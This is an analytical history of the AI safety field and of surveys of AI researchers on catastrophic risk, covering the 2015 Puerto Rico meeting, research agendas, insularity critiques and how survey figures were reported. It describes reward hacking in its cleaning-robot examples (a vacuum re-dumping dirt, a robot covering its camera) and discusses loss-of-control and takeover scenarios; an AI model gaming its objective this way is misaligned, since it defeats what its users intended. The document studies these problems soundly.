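Ng answered the claim, so strictly speaking he did not treat it as fringe. His emphasis on sentience and evil was weak, because Bostrom's paperclip machine needs neither. His strong point was to ask what anyone could usefully do about such a machine in 2015, a question the people who were worried had not answered to the satisfaction of most engineers.

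The "Luddite" label came from outside the research community. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, who had won 27 per cent of a public vote among ten nominees. Its president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, the best-known winners, were not personally Luddites, but objected that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" would frighten policymakers and erode support for research (ITIF, 2016). *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a blog post from the computing society ACM's magazine Ubiquity, called the award "dumb".

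| Act | Who draws the line, and against whom | Feature used to exclude | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009 | AI researchers, against lay people, futurists and novelists | Not belonging to the field | Stated: to reassure the public and direct attention to nearer problems |
| Ng, 2015 | People "shipping AI technology", against people who do not | Lack of practical experience, and of anything productive to do | Partly stated: to get leaders to discuss jobs |
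| ITIF, 2016 | A think tank, against "alarmists" | Likeness to science fiction, and harm to investment | Stated: to protect support for AI |

Two of these features could change without anyone learning anything new about superintelligence. If prominent AI researchers began to give the warning, it would no longer come from outside the field, and Ng's complaint about unproductive work would be much weaker if somebody found experiments to do. Both changes had begun before the think tank gave its award.

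### How the warning got in

The first change was in the technology. From 2012, neural networks, programs that learn from examples, improved very quickly at recognising images and speech. In his slides for *Intelligence Explosion*, a January 2015 talk, Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings "came from outside AI" and had seemed too alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because "machine perception is starting to work (finally!)". Researchers had spent decades on methods of planning and reasoning that assumed somebody would give machines the ability to see and hear, and they could now connect those methods to the world. Selman added that the field had not predicted this advance, and that many researchers had abandoned neural networks before it came.

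Selman's account matters because it includes evidence among the reasons researchers' views changed, though the new evidence was about what AI could do. Nobody had yet seen a machine escape from control, and Selman did not suggest that anybody had.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in 2014, brought together arguments that had been scattered over websites and philosophy papers. Burden and colleagues say only that the publicity around the book "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding that followed. That caution seems right, since the book came out during rapid advances in deep learning and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

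The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, then invited AI researchers from universities and companies to a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on the first weekend of 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission. Researchers could therefore discuss catastrophe without being quoted in the press against their wishes. The scientific committee of eleven included Horvitz and Selman, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Most of the programme covered jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI, but one three-hour session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

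Participants also agreed on an open letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and declares that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, and it describes itself as continuing the work of the AAAI panel. This made it easy to sign. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun both signed, though they disagreed about the danger. At least eight of the 25 members of the sceptical panel also signed, including Oren Etzioni. Ng is not among the prominent signatories listed on the institute's page. AAAI's own magazine printed the letter when it had nearly 7,000 signatures.

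Several former presidents of the AAAI signed the same list as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which suggests they were no longer embarrassed to be associated with the two men. The signatures are weak evidence of what any of the signers believed.

Wang's essay helps explain why such vague wording worked. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a sociological term for something several communities can share without agreeing on what it means. A researcher who wanted self-driving cars not to crash and one who feared superintelligence could both ask for robust AI.

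### Turning the worry into research problems

The letter came with a longer document of the same title, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) later published. They divide the technical work into four parts and gloss three of them with an engineer's question:

- **Verification** means proving that a system has the properties its designers specified. ("Did I build the system right?")
- **Validity** means making sure that a system which meets its specification does not also do something unwanted. ("Did I build the right system?")
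- **Security** means preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- **Control** means keeping the ability to intervene once the system is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

Their example of a failure of validity is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. Because it can empty its own container, it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. As in the paperclip factory, the machine does exactly what it was asked to do and defeats the purpose of the request. An engineer could work on this problem without having an opinion on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

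The second half of the document concerns AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks. Russell and his co-authors argue that few researchers would confidently call the chance of such AI negligible, and that a small chance justifies a modest investment in research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They do not try to show that such AI is likely, so accepting their argument requires much less belief than accepting Yudkowsky's did. But the argument assumes that the research would help, which is less certain than an insurer's promise to pay. They raise one problem that shows how hard it might be for the research to succeed. A system that rewrites itself would need to verify its successor, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in any straightforward way, establish that another system of the same strength is reliable.

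After the letter, the Future of Life Institute gave about seven million dollars to 37 research projects in the summer of 2015. The money came from the ten million dollars that Musk had pledged and a contribution from a philanthropic foundation. The sum was small by the standards of AI companies, but it gave university researchers funding for a topic that had been awkward to work on.

Then, in June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), they turned the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda of five problems. Amodei and his colleagues explained each one with an imaginary cleaning robot:

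- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns points for seeing no mess, so it covers its camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** it must learn to throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, though its owner has no time to check every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it should experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
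- **Distributional shift:** habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines. This was almost a direct reply to Ng's complaint that the work was not productive. A doctoral student could build a simulated robot, watch it cheat, try a remedy and publish the result at an ordinary machine-learning conference. The warnings of 1951, 1960 and 1965 had not offered researchers experiments like these.

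Russell had a standing in the field that the outsiders lacked, because his textbook had taught much of the profession. Critics could not dismiss the warning as ignorant of AI without saying the same of him. He spoke on the first morning in Puerto Rico, was the first author of the research priorities, and in 2016 founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. Transformer names him and Bostrom as the established academics who brought the subject to mainstream researchers.

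These causes are hard to rank because they came within about two years of one another and the same people were behind several of them. Still, Selman's account and the timing suggest that deep learning made researchers willing to listen, while the letter, the grants and the five problems gave them a way to take part. AI safety was still not fully accepted in 2021, when *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* described it as a "nascent" community with regular workshops at the big AI conferences but no conference of its own.

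### Were the ideas admitted without their authors?

Physiologists in Edinburgh took over some of phrenology's ideas and kept the phrenologists out. AI professors could have done something similar by adopting the problem and forgetting Yudkowsky.

The records from 2015 mostly suggest the opposite. Bostrom was one of four speakers in the session on the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky sat on its panel with Vinge, whom Rees had placed on the visionary fringe, and Rees himself signed the letter. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Organizer / technical agenda author* (2015) claims that the institute contributed to both the meeting and the document, and Daniel Dewey, one of the document's three authors, did work there. Russell and colleagues also thank Luke Muehlhauser, the director of MIRI, for his comments. On LessWrong, *Slides online from The Future of AI* expressed delight at seeing so many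 familiar names and predicted "another extraordinary year for AI risk concerns going mainstream".

There are still signs of the Edinburgh pattern. Nobody from MIRI or Bostrom's institute sat on the scientific committee. Selman's slides attach Russell's name to "Friendly AI", a term Yudkowsky had been using for well over a decade, though Selman may only have meant Russell's version of the idea. The profession admitted the people who had first written about the problem to the meeting, and it took up the problem itself, but it did not adopt most of their methods. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had relied mainly on mathematics and philosophy, whereas the field that grew after 2016 ran experiments on neural networks.

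Unlike George Combe in Edinburgh, who needed lecture halls and a university chair that his opponents controlled, the people who worried about AI had their own institutes and donors. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped to pay for the Puerto Rico conference and spoke at it. Outsiders like him could not easily be excluded because they were hosting the event.

### How the community makes its knowledge

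Admission did not dissolve the old community into the profession. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue that people interested in existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism have merged into a single community with its own ways of producing knowledge. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority.) Their summary for CITP, a centre for technology policy at Princeton University, lists the four sites that they studied:

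1. Web forums and career advice, through which newcomers learn the ideas and find jobs.
2. Forecasting, in which members estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.
3. Research papers on AI safety.
4. Prize competitions, which pay people for work on questions that the community considers important.

Ahmed and her colleagues say these practices reinforce one another. They imagine a student who reads *Superintelligence* in a university club, takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risk, and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the forums. By then the same community has shaped the student's career and ideas about evidence. Its members work in industry, universities and policy organisations, so their assumptions spread to all three.

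Ahmed and her colleagues give a useful description of how a belief becomes established in institutions. Their account is weaker as a criticism, because young physicists also learn from other physicists what counts as a good problem and where the jobs are, and the account includes no detailed comparison with another research community. Under the rule of symmetry, the same four questions should also be asked about AI ethics, or about the researchers who dismissed the warning in 2009.

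Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) instead examined peer-reviewed work. On 27 September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that linked AI to existential or catastrophic risk, human extinction or loss of control. They found 233 entries, of which 45 were duplicates. Reading the abstracts reduced the remaining 188 to 110, and reading those in full reduced them to 81. At least two of the three researchers read each of these papers, using a shared coding sheet that covered its definition of AI, its treatment of time and probability, and the social and material conditions it considered.

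They found bold claims with little support. Many papers defined dangerous AI by comparing it with people, and a considerable proportion referred to consciousness or sentience, often assuming that machines would eventually become conscious. Ng's objection therefore applies to part of the scholarly literature, though not to Bostrom. Numerical predictions were also common. One author argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while two others speculated that a certain kind of system could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and his colleagues think such figures make their authors seem more precise than the evidence allows. Almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. The philosopher David Thorstad was an exception, arguing that physical limits and declining research productivity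 make runaway growth in machine intelligence implausible.

The reviewers included only papers whose main subject was existential risk, which limits what their findings show. A paper on reward hacking that never mentions extinction would not qualify, and much AI safety research since 2016 has been of that kind. The reviewers had also expected the databases to guarantee careful argument, because the journals in them impose strict standards, but their findings suggest that peer review did little to filter out weak arguments on this subject. They report these findings in words like "many" and "almost no", without counts, and they openly want regulators to attend to present harms instead. Their review is good evidence about scholarly writing on extinction by AI, but weak evidence about experimental AI safety research.

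### The charge of insularity

*The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the most common complaint about the field today, that its members talk mostly to each other. The same few donors, most of them close to effective altruism, pay for much of the research and for the programmes that train researchers. The largest, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than 205 million dollars into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Colleagues in the San Francisco Bay Area are often friends, housemates or couples. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research group, admitted that taking someone he already knew was much easier than vetting "a random person from the internet".

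The worry is that if everyone who checks a result already expects AI to be dangerous, they will tend to read ambiguous results as evidence of danger. The article quotes researchers who see a parallel in the 1970s, when scientists who hoped to teach language to apes read too much into what the apes did. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety reinvent existing methods because they do not read the older literature. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also cites scholars who think the AI safety community's ties to effective altruism and longtermism have made it ideologically uniform and shut other people out.

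The best explanation for the field's insularity is its history. For about a decade the profession that now finds these researchers insular left them outside, and hardly anyone else would work on the subject, so they were bound to know each other. Members of the field also point out that other fields have cliques. Academics marry each other so often that the difficulty of finding two jobs in one city has a name, the "two-body problem". But members' usual answer is that publishing takes too long. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also in poor condition, with overworked reviewers handing papers to chatbots.

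That explains the insularity but doesn't make it harmless. The best test would be whether outsiders check the field's results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, made a start by coding ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is very small, Navaie coded it alone, and he did not code ordinary machine-learning papers for comparison. He thinks independent verification is limited in mainstream AI too. The pilot therefore supports the complaint that alignment research gets too little outside checking, but it can't show that AI safety is worse than neighbouring fields.

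According to *Studying People to Study AI*, the field has also expanded, partly in response to critics, into AI governance and "system safety", which treats a machine together with the people and organisations around it. Relations with AI ethics still range from open confrontation to attempts at joint work. The term "AI safety" is itself disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI counts as AI safety, and find that it conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field talk.

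### The field in 2026

AI safety now has the ordinary marks of a research field. Besides the workshops, it has a conference, first held in Paris in February 2025 by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell helped to found. Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced alignment researchers, grew about twentyfold in three years, and by late 2025 it was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

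The change can also be seen in researchers' careers. *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of biographies for the Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico conference, describes Paul Christiano as a doctoral student who blogs about AI and philanthropy. He later worked at OpenAI, helped write *Concrete Problems*, founded a research centre and became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Amodei, that paper's first author, runs Anthropic.

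The centre of the field has since moved out of universities, which were slow to accept it, and AI companies and well-funded nonprofits now do much of the work. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department has, and only a company's own staff can examine its best models fully. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before publication, mostly to check how they would look. A former OpenAI researcher quoted in the same article said there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If that is typical, companies' publications will tend to understate any dangers their researchers find.

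## What surveys of AI researchers found and how each side used them

If companies screen their researchers' papers for anything that might look bad, an anonymous questionnaire may better show what those researchers think about catastrophe. Computer scientists have answered such questionnaires since 1972. Both people who warn of catastrophe and people who reject the warning have quoted the results, sometimes from the same survey.

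### Why people count experts

Few journalists or legislators can assess an argument about instrumental convergence themselves, but all of them can understand whether most specialists accept or reject it. Surveying experts applies Shapin's point about trust in a single witness to a whole profession.

At first the two sides only exchanged lists of names. In May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam pointed out in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, who had all expressed alarm, were not AI researchers. He asked what "actual AI researchers" thought, and quoted Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who said that the popular fear confuses intelligence with autonomy. The blogger Scott Alexander replied with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which listed eminent professors and industry scientists who took the danger seriously. Since each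 man chose his own names, neither list could show which opinion was more common. Alexander didn't think the camps were far apart. In a passage quoted in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015), he joked that both wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem and nobody to panic, and differed only in which of these they said first.

A poll can show which opinion is more common, but answering it doesn't make someone an expert on the question. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Roman Yampolskiy calls many of the sceptics "wrong experts", because knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to make it safe. He says someone can know everything about cement without knowing where to put a building's emergency exits. The comparison is fair, but it applies to both sides. Yampolskiy also cites open letters signed by thousands of practitioners as proof of a broad consensus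 on AI risk, but by his own reasoning, knowing how to build AI doesn't qualify them to judge that risk either.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports the largest of these surveys, acknowledges that its respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill in forecasting. Its results are good evidence of how seriously researchers take the warning, but much weaker evidence of whether the warning is true.

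### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Etzioni had sat on the AAAI's sceptical panel in 2009 and signed the open letter of 2015. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous poll on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, members it honours for sustained contributions to the field. The poll's single question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41 per cent) replied.

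| When superintelligence will come | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0 | 0% |
| 10 to 25 years from now | 6 | 7.5% |
| Later than that | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

That September Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He added the last two rows together and concluded that about 92 per cent of the Fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He also printed some of their comments. One, repeated by the bioethics news site BioEdge, called Bostrom "a professional scare monger", and another compared him to Donald Trump.

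Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. His conclusion followed only if a danger more than 25 years away is no danger, and by that logic people should also ignore climate change. Russell had taken the poll himself and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's headline had the effect of counting one of the warning's best-known advocates among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell added that the same answers would have supported the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. Bostrom's argument didn't need an early date either, and he thought the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late ones.

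Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni had measured opinion on timing and reported it as opinion on catastrophe. They pointed instead to Bostrom's survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers, writing that more than half of those who responded saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This evidence was weaker than they made it sound, because only 29 of the hundred had responded and an outcome can be bad on balance without being a catastrophe.

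In his response of 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for the Trump comparison and welcomed what he saw as agreement that scientists should judge such risks by data. He did not defend the inference that advanced AI is harmless because it is far off, and said of the remaining differences that "time will tell".

### The surveys from 1972 to 2023

In the earliest known poll on the subject, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about machine intelligence in 1972. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes his brief account. One question was about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie gave no exact counts, and nobody knows what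 his respondents understood by a takeover. Still, the lack of research on the problem in those decades can't have come from unanimous disbelief, which fits the suggestion that scientists ignored the warning partly because it gave them nothing to work on.

Müller and Bostrom's survey, from 2012 and 2013, asked people to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then gave probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, for five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31 per cent) replied. On average they gave the worst outcome a probability of 18 per cent, though there was a large difference between groups of respondents.

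| Group | Replies | Mean chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 8% |

About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The technical researchers in the other two groups gave the worst outcome a probability less than half the overall average.

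AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, avoided hand-picked groups by writing to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. In its surveys, which Katja Grace has led since 2016, respondents assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and assign probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five outcomes. One outcome is extremely bad, with "human extinction" given as the example. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey from 2019 with a very similar question.

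| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 20% | 2% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

The median is the middle answer when all answers are ranked from lowest to highest. In 2019, a comparable group's median answer was less than half the 5 per cent that people often quote as though it were a settled fact about the profession.

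AI Impacts saw its first survey as a way to tell whether worried researchers were "a loud minority" or were voicing a wider concern. It concluded that the concern was wider, since nearly half of respondents wanted more safety research and only 11 per cent thought the field already gave it too much priority. But people can want more safety research without fearing catastrophe, so these answers supported the case for safety research better than they supported the warning of catastrophe.

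### One set of answers, several headlines

In 2023, 2,704 people answered the question about outcomes. Imagine them as a line of 100 researchers, in order of the chance they gave to an extremely bad one:

- The first 42 gave less than 5 per cent.
- The next 20 gave at least 5 per cent but less than 10.
- The last 38 gave 10 per cent or more.

The median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 5 per cent, so "a typical AI researcher says 5 per cent" is accurate. "Over a third say 10 per cent or more" is also accurate, because 38 per cent did. Someone who wanted a higher single figure could cite the mean of 9 per cent, which a few very high answers pulled up. To reassure people, someone could say that four in ten researchers put the chance below 5 per cent.

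According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, newspaper headlines in January 2024 all made some version of the claim that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines presented the median of a very wide range of guesses as a joint finding.

Another popular version held that half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, accuses the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the physicist Max Tegmark of spreading it. The closest support comes from a 2022 survey in which AI Impacts asked 162 people how likely humans were to lose control of AI and so cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10 per cent. In 2023, 51 per cent of the 661 people who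 were asked the same question answered at least 10 per cent. So the claim is roughly true of the people who answered that question, if "kill everyone" is changed to "kill or permanently disempower everyone". It is not true of those who answered the broader question about outcomes, 38 per cent of whom gave a chance of at least 10 per cent.

Sceptics could have quoted the 2023 survey too. In it, 55 per cent of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI came to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Of the eleven worrying scenarios that Grace and colleagues listed, the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The survey also found that 68 per cent thought a good outcome from advanced AI more likely than a bad one. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance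 to an extremely bad outcome, so a poll in which most professors are optimistic about AI does not contradict one in which most see a real chance of disaster.

### Before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts closed its 2022 survey on 3 August, nearly four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It ran the next one in October 2023, after two widely publicised open letters and governments' first moves to regulate AI.

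| | June–August 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of outdoing people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 68% | 70% |

Researchers brought their forecasts of capable machines forward by thirteen years, but their estimates of catastrophe did not rise, and on two of the three measures they fell. The warning gained far more public credibility in those months, but the typical researcher did not become more afraid. Most of the change in researchers' views had come earlier. The share who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Over the same six years, the median chance they gave to an extremely good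 outcome fell from 20 to 10 per cent.

Some of the fall between 2022 and 2023 may be an artefact of who answered. Different people responded each time, and the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues where the 2022 survey had used two, although respondents from the original two answered much like the rest. More than a quarter of respondents abandoned the 2022 survey before the end, compared with 5 per cent in 2023. If the people who left were less worried than those who stayed, the 2022 figures are too high. Small changes in opinion can also leave the median unchanged, because people guessing at a probability tend to choose round numbers such as 5 per cent.

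### Who answered

About 85 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023 did not reply to its survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She suspected that the people who did reply were more junior, or keen to be heard. She also objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

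In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that she paid respondents $50 each so that people without strong views would take part, and that hardly anyone quit when they reached the questions about risk. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 per cent, as everyone else. This is her best evidence, because such people are unlikely to have taken the survey to spread alarm.

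Mitchell was partly right about seniority. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to reply as the average researcher. But this made little difference to the result, because 59 per cent of the highly cited respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents. Her complaint about the ethics conferences still stands, because a survey that leaves them out can't represent researchers in AI ethics.

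About 1,560 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the danger negligible, those respondents would be between 8 and 9 per cent of the people contacted, enough to refute the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. Grace cites that belief as a main reason for doing the survey. The stronger claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5 per cent chance assumes that those who didn't respond hold similar views to those who did, which Grace has made plausible but cannot prove.

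### What the questions did to the answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required him to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Grace points out that half of respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction. This addresses the complaint that the survey was only about doom, but it doesn't show that the order of the questions had no effect.

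AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the wording had some effect on the answers.

| Cause in the question (2023) | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |

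Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, but respondents gave it a higher median probability. The difference in shares is small enough to be chance, though consistent estimates would have differed in the other direction. The means differ more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean answer to the first question as 16.2 per cent, whereas the mean for an extremely bad outcome, from largely the same population, was 9 per cent. People seem to give a disaster a lower probability when they also have to assign probabilities to four other outcomes.

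Forecasts of dates were even less stable. Respondents who were asked when there would be an even chance of machines surpassing people at every task gave an aggregate answer of 17 years, while the probabilities others gave for fixed years implied 34 years. In another part of the survey, respondents did not expect machines to be able to take over every occupation until 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues themselves treat these results as evidence that the forecasts are unreliable.

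In the most extreme case, Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell nearly a millionfold when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers react in the same way, their 5 per cent might mean a risk close to zero. Grace doubts this, arguing that someone who meant one in a million would probably enter 0 or 1, and that many respondents entered 10 per cent or more. Her argument makes it hard to read 5 per cent as a millionth, but it gives no reason to prefer 5 per cent to the 2 per cent of 2019.

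Grace also concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5 per cent refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and in her experience AI researchers worry more about those than about extinction. The headlines about wiping out humanity were therefore too narrow. The survey's wording is closer to the catastrophe claim, which includes a permanent loss of control.

Critics are also suspicious of the surveys' funding, some of which came from Open Philanthropy, the AI safety funder now called Coefficient Giving. Grace answers that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents to reduce bias, and that such funding was easy to find without having to please anyone. The published questions and anonymised data are a better safeguard than her assurance, because critics can check them for bias.

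### Forecasters and the newest surveys

If AI researchers are poor forecasters, one could ask skilled forecasters instead. In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked 88 "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median was 0.38 per cent, while the AI experts in the same study gave 3 per cent. But superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within a few years. Good short-range forecasters can also be pessimistic about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group, largely junior AI professionals, whose median forecasts on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 per cent.

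Several newer surveys are about capability and timing, and so have the same limitation as Etzioni's poll. For a report in March 2025, the AAAI asked 475 people, most of them academics, whether scaling up existing methods would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel polled that April and May. The median expert expected AGI by 2050, if it came this century, and 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. None of the published questions concerned extinction. The experts may have underestimated the pace of progress. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4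 hours, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about the reasons for their views. He found two broad outlooks, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and another that treats it as an agent people may be unable to control. Although 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts tended to know least about such ideas. This suggests that some sceptics reject arguments they have not encountered. Their scepticism could also explain why they know less, since people seldom study the literature on a danger they find far-fetched.

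A small survey from 2026 did ask about extinction, using a version of AI Impacts' first question. The audience answered it before a public event on the subject at Harvard, and the median answer fell between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the researchers' 5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to come, and also to changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI. The researchers' figure, which people usually quote, comes from October 2023. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still listed the results as "coming soon".

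## Whom the press treats as an authority on AI catastrophe

Few people read surveys of AI researchers. Most hear about AI catastrophe from a single person quoted by a journalist, and they judge the warning partly by who that person is. Between 2014 and 2026, journalists first favoured famous people from outside the field, then its eminent founders, and then company insiders.

### Famous people from other fields

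Two people who were not AI researchers warned of AI catastrophe in late 2014. In October Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In December the cosmologist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) sets out a chronology of prestigious commentators' warnings about AI in the press from 2014 to 2018 and traces their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls these commentators expanding experts, because their expertise in their own fields is undeniable but their knowledge of AI is questionable. Galanos found that this sequence of events had systematically shaped the view of AI as an existential threat, and that AI experts were largely absent from the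 debate. Galanos recommends bringing AI experts into policymaking and studying both the networks that connect the famous commentators and the purposes and origins of the new institutes that study the future and its risks.

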